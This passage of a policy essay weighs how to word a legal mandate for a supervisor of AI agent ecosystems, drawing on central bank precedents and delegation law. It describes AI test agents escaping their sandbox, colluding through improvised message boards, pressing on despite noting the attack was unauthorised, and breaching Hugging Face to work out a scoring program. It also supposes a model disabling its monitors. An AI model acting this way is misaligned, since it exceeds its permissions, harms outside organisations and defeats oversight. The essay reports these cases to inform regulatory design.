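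The agents counted wouldn't be exactly equal, and agents on the same model might fail together, so the count should distinguish between large and small sums and record which model each agent uses. Firms might split one large transfer into many small ones to stay out of the count, a trick banks already look for in money laundering. But inspectors can verify a permission by looking at an agent's settings, so a permission is much harder to dispute than a score for autonomy or robustness.

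## Central banks, climate and the limits of delegated power

A good indicator can show that a danger is growing, but not whether dealing with it is the supervisor's job. Central banks have argued over that question since they took up climate change. By 2021 the European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve were all working on it, although no legislature had made climate policy a main task of any of them, and critics saw this as mission creep. The three banks relied on different legal grounds, which largely explain how each fared when politics changed.

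### Three routes into climate policy

The ECB had the firmest legal text to rely on. The EU treaties make price stability its primary objective. Provided this does not compromise price stability, it must also support the Union's general economic policies, to help achieve aims that include a high level of environmental protection. The ECB's Governing Council decided for itself how to use this secondary objective, though it also argued that climate change affects inflation and the safety of the bonds the bank holds. The ECB published a climate plan in July 2021, and from October 2022 it tilted its purchases of company bonds towards firms with lower emissions, better disclosure or more ambitious targets.

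The tilt had little time to work, because the bank was winding down its purchases to fight inflation. Political support for climate rules in Europe also weakened. In February 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt about 80% of the companies covered by its sustainability reporting rules, which supply data the bank uses. The bank still announced in July 2025 that it would reduce the value it gives some company bonds as security for loans, depending on how exposed the bonds were to the shift away from fossil fuels. Governments could remove the bank's secondary objective only if every member state agreed to amend the treaties.

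That protection is also the source of the main objection to what the bank did, because voters who disliked its choice had no practical way to reverse it. The Union's aims include full employment and solidarity between member states, and the treaties don't rank them. One treaty article requires EU policies to take the environment into account, but another requires the same for employment. The Governing Council could have tilted its purchases towards employers in poor regions instead.

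In Britain an elected minister chose to add climate to the central bank's remit. The Bank of England must support the government's economic policy, subject to price stability, and the Treasury defines that policy in its remit letters. In March 2021 Chancellor Rishi Sunak rewrote the letters to include the transition to a net zero economy. In November the Bank began tilting its £20 billion portfolio of company bonds towards greener issuers. Three months later it decided to sell the whole portfolio to help reduce inflation.

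Later chancellors changed the emphasis again. In November 2023 a House of Lords committee warned that the Bank's remit had grown too wide. Jeremy Hunt gave climate less prominence, and the Bank cut back its climate work. Rachel Reeves, his Labour successor, restored the emphasis in November 2024. Changes like these waste effort, since a team that models flood losses takes years to build. But voters could see who had made each change and vote against the government responsible.

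The Federal Reserve had neither a secondary objective of this kind nor a minister's letter. Congress directs it to use monetary policy to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, and expects it to keep banks sound. Axios' *Federal Reserve joins multinational climate group* (2020) reported that the Fed's board voted unanimously in December 2020 to join the Network for Greening the Financial System. Its chair, Jerome Powell, described the aim as understanding how climate change affects the financial system (Federal Reserve, 2020). Central Banking's *Federal Reserve joins NGFS* linked the timing to Donald Trump's election defeat a few weeks earlier.

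Powell tried to keep the commitment narrow. In January 2023 he said that the Fed would not be a "climate policymaker", and that using its tools to promote a greener economy without explicit legislation would be inappropriate. Republicans in Congress still criticised its membership of the climate consortium (Associated Press, *Federal Reserve says it will leave climate change organization*, 2025). On 17 January 2025, three days before Trump returned to office, the board announced that it had left, after a 5–0 vote with two abstentions (Jean Yung, *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium*). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also left, and its new acting chair had made a similar argument about its mandate (Mayer Brown, 2025). In October 2025 the regulators withdrew climate guidance they had issued to the largest banks two years earlier.

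The Federal Reserve (2025) said it left the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) because the network had broadened into issues "outside of the Board's statutory mandate". This is partly right, since NGFS (2025) described its subject as climate and nature. But Axios reported in 2020 that the network also wanted to mobilise low-carbon investment, so the aim furthest from the Fed's mandate was already there when the Fed joined. The relevant law didn't change between the Fed's joining and leaving. The board probably expected to be attacked over its membership and left before that happened.

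Central banks have done two kinds of climate work. Asking a lender what floods would do to its mortgages is ordinary supervision, but steering credit towards greener firms means deciding which industries should grow. A supervisor of AI agents would face the same distinction. It could reasonably ask how many hospitals depend on one model, but favouring domestic developers over foreign ones would be industrial policy.

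### House prices by order of a minister

Governments can also push a central bank beyond its usual task. House prices in New Zealand rose by about a fifth in the year to February 2021, after the Reserve Bank cut its interest rate to 0.25%. Finance Minister Grant Robertson suggested adding house prices to the bank's monetary policy remit, but the bank preferred to deal with them through its lending rules. Robertson made the change that February under powers the law already gave him, so Parliament did not vote on it.

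From March, the committee that set interest rates had to assess how its decisions affected the government's policy of supporting "more sustainable house prices", partly by dampening investors' demand for existing homes. Under a separate direction, the bank had to consider the same policy when it wrote rules for lenders. The committee's targets were still inflation and employment, so it had to explain its effect on house prices but did not have to change that effect.

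House prices kept rising until late 2021 and then fell by more than 15%, as the bank raised interest rates to bring down inflation. The bank had announced stricter deposit rules for property investors two weeks before the direction, so little can be credited to the direction. Robertson could fairly say that he had acted openly and that voters could remove him. But he had also made the bank share the blame for a problem that depended heavily on planning, tax and housebuilding, which his own government could influence. In December 2023, under a new government, Parliament narrowed the bank's monetary policy objective to price stability.

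A minister could similarly direct a supervisor of agents to consider call-centre jobs or the success of local AI companies. A statute could guard against this by listing the subjects a direction may cover, and by making each direction lapse unless the legislature approves it.

### Tucker's conditions for delegating power

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out principles in *Unelected Power* (2018) for deciding when a democracy should give power to officials whom voters can't remove. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, he argues that expertise is not a sufficient reason, because experts could publish advice and let politicians decide. Commitment is a better reason, because politicians who need to win the next election are more tempted to abandon a policy whose benefits come later than are officials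 who have staked their reputations on it.

Tucker would delegate to an independent agency only if all seven of his conditions hold. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them from his book.

| Tucker's condition | How a supervisor of agent ecosystems would do |
|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | Well for outages, less well for security cascades, badly for economic shocks and loss of control |
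| Society's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major cost | Partly. Few people want runaway systems, but they disagree about how much progress to give up to prevent them |
| Governments have trouble committing to the policy | Yes. A government enjoying an investment boom will be tempted to relax the rules |
| The tools should work, and outside experts exist to judge them | Partly. Manual fallbacks are familiar, but nobody has much experience of shutting down a widely used model, and many experts work for the developers |
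| The agency won't make big choices about distribution, values or political power | Yes for most outages. No if it covers job losses or decides which models may exist |
| The legislature can oversee the agency and the policy | Possible, but committees would need technical staff and access to confidential tests |
| Society can give officials the esteem that binds them to the goal | Uncertain. A new body has no prestige yet, and developers can pay far more |

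Preventing outages suits an independent agency fairly well on these tests, and the other aims suit it much less. *Building an Effective Financial Stability Policy Framework* (Demekas, 2019) found that financial stability itself passed only the commitment test among four similar tests devised by the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini. Besides the problems Mersch raised with measuring success and sharing out costs, society has not settled how much risk it will accept.

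Tucker disagrees in part. He counts financial stability as a purpose on which the public broadly agrees, because nobody argues for more crises, and gives environmental policy as a field where such agreement is missing. The Fed's history supports him. Haltom and Weinberg (2017), in *Does the Fed Have a Financial Stability Mandate?*, trace how it took on stability without an explicit mandate. Its first public strategic plan, for 1997 to 2002, already included financial stability. A near-final version of the Dodd-Frank Act would have made the Fed's board responsible for reducing risks to the country's financial stability, but Congress dropped the clause. The Fed kept the role anyway, helped by the narrower stability duties that did become law, but it remained in the climate network for only four years.

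Demekas and Tucker both propose dividing decisions between politicians and the agency. Demekas would have elected politicians define the objective and the acceptable level of risk, and let the agency choose how to meet them. Tucker would define stability as resilience, meaning that core services keep working under stress, with politicians approving the degree of resilience. For AI agents, a legislature might require hospitals to be able to continue essential work for two days after losing any one model. Money and Banking mentions a limit on the expected frequency of crises, but officials could spend a career under a once-in-50-years limit without learning whether they had met it, whereas they could test the two-day standard in a drill. Demekas warns that such standards can give a false sense of security, because a system built to survive one kind of shock may fail under another.

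Tucker also has five rules for designing the agency:

- **Purposes and powers.** Legislators should set an objective that people can monitor, and rank the objectives if there are several. An AI law should therefore specify whether switching off a dangerous model takes priority over keeping services running. Tucker also rules out ruinous fines, which would exclude the "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders-Casar bill.
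- **Procedures.** A committee should decide by equal votes, with long, staggered terms and no single politician choosing all its members. This matters for an agency that could stop a product used by millions.
- **Operating principles.** The agency should publish how it plans to use its discretion, for example what evidence would lead it to order a developer to withdraw an update.
- **Transparency.** Legislators need enough information to judge the agency and, separately, the law itself. Publishing details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, so a committee might have to see some of them in private.
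- **Emergencies.** The law should settle in advance what happens when a disaster reaches the limits of the agency's powers. If an attack spread through a company outside the perimeter, elected politicians would have to extend the powers.

These principles apply to agencies that politicians can't easily direct. H.R. 9917 and the FRONTIER Act would instead give emergency powers to cabinet secretaries, whom a president can dismiss. Tucker considers political control sensible for tasks that can't meet his conditions. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of the book, adds that handing an agency an unresolved dispute moves the dispute without settling it, and makes people trust better-founded delegations less. A legislature could therefore make an independent authority responsible for outages and leave the decision to shut down a major model to a minister, who would act on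 the authority's published advice. The minister would need to be reachable at any hour.

### Why vague and crowded mandates go wrong

Tucker would give one agency several missions only if they are closely connected and combining them produces materially better results. Managing outages and managing security cascades probably qualify, because the same map of shared models and software would help with both. Tucker would also give each mission its own committee, because officials otherwise favour the most visible one.

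This worry comes from economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort between tasks. In a simple version with two tasks, the worker's reward is:

reward = fixed salary + *a* × (measured result of task 1) + *b* × (measured result of task 2)

If both tasks draw on the same hours, the worker will do both only if they are rewarded at the same rate. When nobody can measure the result of the second task, it cannot be rewarded, so any reward for the first pulls effort away from the second. Holmström and Milgrom show that it can be better to drop the first reward too and pay a flat salary, provided the worker will do a reasonable job without a bonus.

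A legislature can't easily do the same for a supervisor, whose rewards are praise, promotion and a bigger budget. Newspapers will count outages whatever the statute contains. Suppose an authority has ten teams to divide between preventing outages and preventing loss of control. The first team on either task prevents £50 million of harm a year, and each further team on the same task prevents £5 million less than the one before. With five teams on each, the authority prevents £400 million of harm. If it moves all ten to outages, the harm it prevents from outages rises from £200 million to £275 million, but the total falls by £125 million. Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the others in another, much as Tucker's separate committees would.

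Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, looked at officials who earn no bonuses but care about their reputations. Outsiders judge an official's ability from results, which also depend on luck. A simplified version of their argument gives the weight that outsiders should put on results:

weight = *V* ÷ (*V* + *n* × *L*)

*V* is the variation in ability between officials, *L* is the variation due to luck in each mission, and *n* is the number of missions judged together. If *V* and *L* are equal, the weight is a half with one mission and a fifth with four. Extra effort therefore does 60% less for an official's reputation with four missions than with one, so the official has less reason to make it.

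A fuzzy mission, in which outsiders don't know what the agency was trying to do, weakens the incentive further. If an AI authority had a bad year for outages, it could claim to have been concentrating on security, and nobody could prove otherwise. The theoretical model omits two considerations that favour combining missions: officials may care about the work itself, and one inspection of an AI model can serve several purposes.

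The same reasoning explains inaction bias. Suppose a supervisor could order a measure that costs firms £100 million and would remove a 2% chance of a £20 billion disaster. The expected benefit is £400 million, so the order is worth making. But the official is certain to face complaints about the cost after acting, and has only a 2% chance of being blamed for a disaster after waiting. The official will therefore wait unless the blame would feel at least 50 times worse than the complaints. The disaster would cost society 200 times as much as the measure, but the official's penalty is limited to losing the job.

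A vague mandate adds to the bias, because after a disaster officials can argue that preventing it was someone else's responsibility. Where a product needs approval before sale, as under the Sanders-Casar bill, the same bias causes delay. Critics of medicines agencies argue that the public sees the victims of a bad drug but not the patients who died waiting for a good one. A licensing body for AI models might likewise approve too few models, while a supervisor with only emergency powers might intervene too rarely.

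### How much vagueness American courts allow

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so Congress can't simply hand it to an agency. Since 1928 the courts have asked whether a statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, as the Harvard Law Review notes in its comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

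*FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025, concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. The telecoms regulator sets how much companies pay into it. The challengers wanted Congress to set a numerical cap or rate, but six of the nine justices rejected that demand. A statute must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority, and must give more guidance when the agency can affect the whole economy. An objective to protect the stability of AI agents would probably meet this test if the law also defined what it covered and listed the regulator's powers. A bare objective covering every industry would be riskier, particularly as three justices dissented.

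Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately that delegations to independent agencies raise "substantial questions" under the Constitution, because the president does not control those agencies. American law could therefore make it hard to create the kind of body Tucker recommends.

Statutes that pass this test can still fail to authorise a particular action. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from requiring a shift away from coal power under a loosely worded provision of the Clean Air Act. In February 2026 the Court struck down Trump's tariffs, holding that the power to regulate imports under an emergency law did not include the power to impose tariffs (Congressional Research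 Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine (King, Farah and Clark, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*, 2026), and the other three reached the same result from the statute's text alone.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that emergency powers are not exempt from the major questions doctrine, and that courts should be sceptical when officials cite an emergency to take over powers that belong to Congress (SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026)). His view on the doctrine did not win a majority. Even so, a supervisor who ordered a widely used model offline under a general duty to protect stability would probably lose in court, so the statute would need to name that power.

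The Supreme Court has also ended judges' 40-year practice of generally accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what the statute means. This makes it harder for an agency to change a key term's meaning with each administration, as the Financial Stability Oversight Council did with "threat". *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research*, from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which backed the challenge to broad delegation, notes that Justice Elena Kagan cited *Loper Bright* when she read the telecoms regulator's powers narrowly.

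Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term, and a court then checks mainly that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. If a law used "loss of control" without defining it, a court might settle the meaning years after the first emergency order. If the law instead let the supervisor define the term by rule, within stated limits, developers would know the meaning sooner and the definition would be more likely to survive a challenge.

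### The European limit

The 1958 case *Meroni v High Authority* limits delegation in EU law. The High Authority, which ran the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two private-law bodies operate a subsidy scheme for scrap metal. The Court of Justice ruled that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it could review against objective criteria, not wide discretion to make economic policy.

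The Court has since applied the rule less strictly. In 2014 it upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to ban short selling (bets that a price will fall) in an emergency. The legislation set out when the authority could act, whom it had to consult and how often it had to review a ban. A new EU agency for AI agents could receive similar powers, but not a general power to take whatever measures stability requires. The AI Office has more freedom because it is part of the Commission, which gets its executive powers from the treaties.

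The EU's system for closing failing banks shows how an agency can still act fast. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, draws up the plan, and the Commission has 24 hours to endorse it or object to its discretionary parts. In June 2017 they dealt with Spain's Banco Popular overnight. An AI agency could draft an order to withdraw a model and send it to the Commission in the same way.

### The case for broad words

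The BIS study group's case against detailed objectives is stronger in a fast-moving field, where amending a statute may take too long. In 1932, for example, Congress gave the Federal Reserve a broadly worded power to lend to businesses other than banks "in unusual and exigent circumstances". Haltom and Weinberg describe how the Fed made unprecedented emergency loans to investment banks in the crisis of 2007–08, which a precise list written in the Depression would hardly have covered. Congress later tightened the power, and since 2010 the Fed has needed the Treasury secretary's approval to use it and can't design a loan programme to rescue one firm.

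The benefit depended on Congress being willing to tighten the wording later. When Congress is unwilling, somebody else decides what the words mean. Tucker's example is American competition law, whose objectives are so vague that judges could switch from one school of economic thought to another without a vote in Congress. The economist Diane Coyle disputed his application of the principles to competition policy, and Luigi Zingales defended his underlying point that appointed experts need constraints.

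The telecoms statute in *Consumers' Research* combines the two approaches. Congress described the services the fund supports as "an evolving level", so the regulator can add new technology without new legislation. But the regulator must consider whether each service is essential to education, health or safety, and the Court held that it may fund only services that are essential, widely used and affordable. A law on AI agents could let the supervisor update its list of protected services in the same way, using fixed criteria such as whether lives depend on the service and whether people could do the work by hand. The criteria would probably last longer than any list of products, but a legislature in 2026 can't be sure of that, so it should also set a date for reviewing them.

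## Four ways to write the mandate, tested on the same events

Broad wording can cover dangers that nobody foresaw, while precise wording is easier to enforce. To weigh these advantages, a drafter can apply different wordings to the same events. The four clauses below are illustrations that no legislature has proposed, and their numbers are arbitrary.

### The specimen clauses

- Open clause: "The Authority shall protect the stability of AI agent ecosystems."
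- Example clause: "The Authority shall identify and reduce risks to the stability of AI agent ecosystems, including the failure of a model that many agents share, sudden economic disturbance from agents' combined actions, the spread of a security compromise, and the loss of human control over agents."
- Threshold clause: "The Authority shall act if, and only if, the conduct or failure of AI agents has caused (a) the loss of an essential service to one million people for 24 hours, (b) economic losses of €1 billion within 30 days, (c) unauthorised access to the systems of 100 organisations, or (d) ten deaths through a system that its operator could not stop."
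- Ranked clause: "The Authority shall, in this order of priority, (1) preserve people's ability to direct, correct and stop AI agents, (2) limit the spread of security compromises, (3) keep essential services running, and (4) prevent sudden economic disturbance from agents' combined actions. Each year the Minister shall propose, and Parliament shall vote on, a public remit that sets tolerances for these aims. When an event exceeds a tolerance, or is about to, the Authority shall act or give its reasons for not acting."

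The ranked clause depends on its remit. Suppose this year's remit sets four tolerances:

| Aim | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| Human control | A company must report within 24 hours any agents that use systems or channels closed to them, even in a test, and must stop them within another 24 hours |
| Security | A compromise may reach no more than ten organisations |
| Essential services | No service may go without a working substitute for more than four hours |
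| Economic disturbance | Customers' agents may move no more than 2% of a bank's household deposits in an hour |

The four versions of the law compared here differ only in the wording of the mandate. Each covers every company that develops, supplies or uses agents, including in internal tests. The Authority can demand reports, inspect companies and require safeguards in advance. It can also order a company to limit, suspend or prioritise a service for up to 14 days, and courts can review its orders. Under the threshold clause, "only if" applies to all these powers, so the Authority can't use any of them, even to require safeguards, until a threshold has been crossed.

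### Agents that left their test

The first event is a real one, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation it did with a researcher from Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

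The trouble began two months earlier. OpenAI runs its agents in isolated virtual computers and usually intends them to work alone. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking for it in an internal software store that many agents shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both problems at about that time.

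On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity then overloaded the store, which went down on 4 July. Engineers found that agents had gained administrator access. They removed the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store, which incidentally erased the messages. OpenAI reported that the leaders of the response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

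Agents in the test had to exploit weaknesses in software, but some of the tasks were impossible. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these set up a new message board. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents joined it over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, with some looking for credentials and others for weaknesses, and used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

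No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the test's answers, but wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check their method. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI put more weight on their search for solutions. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

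The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected credentials for several of its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used someone's account at a third company to store material. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

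Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, using AI to sort through its security alerts, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, connected the two incidents and stopped the tests. It told the public on 21 July.

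The evidence for the intrusion is strong because the victim and the company responsible described it separately, but the account of the missed warnings depends mostly on OpenAI. METR's team spent six days at the company and looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, using AI tools to read most of the material. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR wrote that this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report noted otherwise. The team did not check OpenAI's own report. A supervisor would therefore need the power to inspect records itself.

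### Why the Kill Switch Act might not have applied

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) cited the breach as an example of the risks their bill addresses, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026). But the text introduced in the U.S. House is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters probably didn't have this case in mind.

Fox News concluded that the breach would "probably not" have triggered the bill, because of the bill's exclusion for tests. That is probably right, though there is a reasonable argument against it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left any such environment when they ran commands on another company's servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which doesn't have to take place in a controlled environment, and the agents were still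 working on test tasks.

The model behind most of the activity would have fallen outside the bill anyway, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher who summarised the investigation, put its share of the activity at roughly 5%. The bill might not have covered that model either, because its revenue test counts the previous calendar year's earnings from "such technology". If the phrase means one particular model, a model launched in 2026 would have no earnings from 2025. On that reading, no model would be covered in its first calendar year until the Secretary of Homeland Security closed the gap by updating the definitions.

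Without these exclusions, the breach would probably have qualified as a loss-of-control scenario, but the bill would still have worked slowly. Its 15-day reporting deadline, counted from the 27 June alert, would have fallen on 12 July, a day after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. By the time OpenAI understood what had happened, it was already stopping the tests itself.

### Three hypothetical events

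The other three events are invented, and each would mainly cause a different kind of harm.

In the outage, a model that runs agents at 3,000 firms fails for 48 hours. Of these firms, 400 provide essential services to 10,000 people each. Within four hours, 250 of the 400 switch to another model or to manual work. The other 150 can't, so 1.5 million people lose a service. The firms' losses come to €6 million an hour, or €288 million in total.

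The deposit run repeats the earlier example. Customers' agents move €12 billion out of a bank in ten minutes and exhaust its €7.5 billion of liquid assets in just over six minutes, about two hours before an emergency loan arrives. This time a false report about the bank sets off the run, and the bank loses €300 million by selling loans at a discount while it waits for the emergency loan.

In the third case, clerical employment in one country falls steadily from 4 million to 3.4 million over two years, a loss of 25,000 jobs a month. The average clerk earned €2,500 a month. Economists' estimates of the share of the loss due to agents range from a third to all of it. Every agent works as its owner intended.

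### The same events under each clause

Each cell gives, in order, whether the Authority may act, whether it must, how early it could act, and what a court or parliament would check.

| Event | Open clause | Example clause | Threshold clause | Ranked clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Probably may. No clear duty. From late May, if it had demanded reports on tests. A court would check whether the breach threatened "stability". | May. Weak duty. From late May, on the same condition. A court would check whether OpenAI had lost control. | May not. No duty. Never. A court would count the organisations affected. | May. Must, or explain. From late May, if staff had reported what they saw. Parliament would check the response. |
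| Two-day outage | May. No clear duty. Before it happens. A court would check whether the safeguards were proportionate. | May. Weak duty. Before it happens. A court would check the same point. | May, and must. After 24 hours. A court would check the number of people and hours. | May. Must, or explain. Before it happens. Parliament would check the results of drills. |
| Deposit run | Disputed. No clear duty. Before it happens. A court would check whether this was a job for bank supervisors. | May. Weak duty. Before it happens. A court would check whether limits on transfers were proportionate. | May not. No duty. Never. A court would check whether withdrawals are losses. | May. Must, or explain. Before it happens. Parliament would check whether the hourly limit worked. |
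| Fall in clerical jobs | Doubtful. No duty. No fixed point. A court would check whether "stability" includes employment. | Doubtful. No duty. No fixed point. A court would check how far "including" stretches. | Arguably may, and then must. After 16 months at the earliest. A court would check what counts as a loss and who caused it. | May only collect and publish figures. No duty to intervene. From the first month. Parliament would check whether a new remit stretched "sudden". |

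The most worrying result is that the threshold clause does not cover the breach, the only tested event that has happened. The agents entered the systems of four organisations (OpenAI, Hugging Face, the Modal customer and the third company's user), while the threshold is 100. Nobody died, and no published account suggests losses near €1 billion. Lowering the threshold to three organisations would cover the breach but would probably also oblige the Authority to respond to a great many routine hacks.

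The same clause might oblige the Authority to act on clerical jobs. If agents caused the whole fall in those jobs and the clerks found no other work, 400,000 people would be without pay after 16 months, losing a total of €1 billion a month. If agents caused two-thirds of the fall, lost pay would reach €1 billion a month only at the end of the second year, and if they caused a third, it never would. The duty to intervene would thus depend on the share of job losses caused by agents, which economists dispute. Employers would argue that they, not the agents, decided to cut the jobs, and that the wages they saved cancel out the loss. Even if the clerks won, the Authority could only suspend agents for 14 days at a time, which would bring few jobs back.

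The deposit run doesn't trigger the threshold clause either, although €12 billion leaves the bank. The money moves to other banks, so most of it isn't lost, and the €300 million that is lost falls below the threshold. If the run brought down the bank, losses might pass €1 billion, but by then it would be too late to do anything but clean up.

The other clauses let the Authority act on a run, but nobody could write an order in six minutes once the run has started. A limit set beforehand would work. Under the ranked clause's limit of 2% an hour, agents could move €2 billion of the bank's €100 billion of household deposits in the first hour and €4 billion before the emergency loan arrives, and the bank could pay that from its liquid assets. The open clause might allow the same limit, but bank supervisors could object that deposits are their responsibility, and the word "stability" would not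 settle the argument.

The threshold clause covers the outage only after 24 hours, when half of it is over. The Authority could then order other developers to serve the 150 stranded firms first. It could not have required those firms to arrange fallbacks beforehand, which would have cut their disruption from 48 hours to about four. The other clauses let the Authority require this preparation, but only the ranked clause specifies how much is enough, using the same kind of tolerance that British banks already set for themselves.

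The open clause covers the breach less clearly than its broad wording suggests. An official defending an order to OpenAI would have to explain how a few compromised servers threatened the stability of an agent ecosystem when Hugging Face's platform stayed open. Read literally, the clause would even protect the network that 1,200 agents built, which was working well, rather than the people outside it who were harmed. The example clause avoids most of this difficulty by naming loss of control. But it does not specify how far the Authority must reduce the risk, so a court could seldom find that the Authority had done too little.

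The ranked clause has the best results, partly because its remit requires reports on tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A report in late May would have given the Authority about six weeks before the attack. That assumes the team that saw the behaviour recognised it as reportable, and OpenAI's experience in June suggests they might not have.

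Two things could undo this advantage. Developers test agents to see how they misbehave, so the Authority could receive thousands of reports and overlook the important one. The clause also depends on whoever writes the remit. A minister eager for AI investment might give companies 30 days instead of one to stop misbehaving agents. OpenAI stopped the tests 23 days after the alert of 27 June, so it would have met that deadline. Parliament would at least vote on the looser deadline in public, and could restore the stricter one the next year without amending the statute.

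The ranked clause also uses numbers, but inspectors can check most of them in drills and in agents' settings before anything goes wrong. Inspectors can count the deaths and losses in the threshold clause only after they occur.

### One mandate or several

Instead of passing one law covering all four harms, legislators could write a separate mandate for each. A cyber agency could handle security cascades, a regulator of suppliers could handle outages, financial supervisors could handle economic shocks, and a minister could handle loss of control. Outsiders could then judge each body by its own task, which avoids the problem of fuzzy missions. The deposit run and the fall in clerical jobs fit this system well because bank supervisors and elected governments already deal with them.

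The breach would be hard to divide among separate regulators because the agents caused an outage inside OpenAI on 4 July, a compromise that spread to other companies, and a loss of control that lasted for weeks. OpenAI's responders treated the July outage as a security problem, so they closed the gap and restored the service but did not examine the wider loss of control. Separate public bodies could make the same mistake if, for example, the outage regulator closed its case as soon as the service returned. One body with the whole record would have a better chance of connecting the events, though OpenAI was a single organisation and still missed the connection.

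Congress may choose separate mandates for reasons largely unrelated to their merits. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a single House AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Crowell & Moring lists frontier models, cybersecurity and workers' welfare as separate items on the next Congress's agenda. Bills that start in different committees would probably put different agencies in charge.

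A compromise would make one authority responsible for outages, security cascades and loss of control, because the same map of shared models and software would help with all three. Financial supervisors would remain responsible for deposit runs and governments for employment policy, both using the authority's information. This would reduce disputes over who is responsible, but the authority's own aims would still conflict.

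### When preventing one harm causes another

The clearest conflict is a shutdown that restores control but causes an outage. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the Kill Switch Act raised concerns about business continuity. Suppose the model in the outage example works perfectly, but its developer discovers that the model has begun disabling the software that monitors it. Shutting it down would do the same damage as the outage, costing €6 million an hour and leaving 150 firms without a substitute.

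To weigh the two harms, a supervisor would need an accurate estimate of the chance of disaster. If leaving the model on carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each hour of a €10 billion disaster, the expected cost is €10 million an hour and the shutdown is worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, the expected cost is €5 million an hour and it isn't. Nobody could estimate the chance that accurately during an emergency, which is a good reason for Parliament to settle the priority beforehand, as the ranked clause does by putting control first.

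With separate mandates, the developer might receive one order to suspend the model and another to restore hospital services within four hours. Each order would be lawful, and obeying either would mean breaking the other. The statutes would need to specify which one prevails.

Under a strict ranking, a trivial lapse of control would outweigh an outage affecting millions. The tolerances reduce this problem because an episode within them doesn't trigger the duty to act. The Authority could also shut the model down in stages. It could suspend it at once for the 2,850 firms that have a fallback or do not provide essential services, and give the other 150 four hours to move urgent work to staff, with a person approving every action until then. That would immediately cut the number of exposed firms by 95%, but the remaining 5% might be enough to cause serious harm if the agents cooperate. On 8 July,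 more than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours.

Reducing the risk of outages can make agents harder to stop. Dividing the 3,000 firms among three developers' models would limit the damage from one failure, but stopping a group of agents that spanned all three would take orders to three companies, possibly in three countries. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on two models, both OpenAI's, so one company could stop them all. A supervisor that encourages firms to use different developers' models would therefore need an agreed way for developers to act together, and drills to test it.

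Some measures help with more than one harm. A firm that keeps clerks trained to take over from its agents is better prepared for an outage and keeps some people in work, but the effect on employment would be small. If each of the 150 firms without a substitute kept 20 clerks, that would preserve 3,000 of the 600,000 jobs lost.

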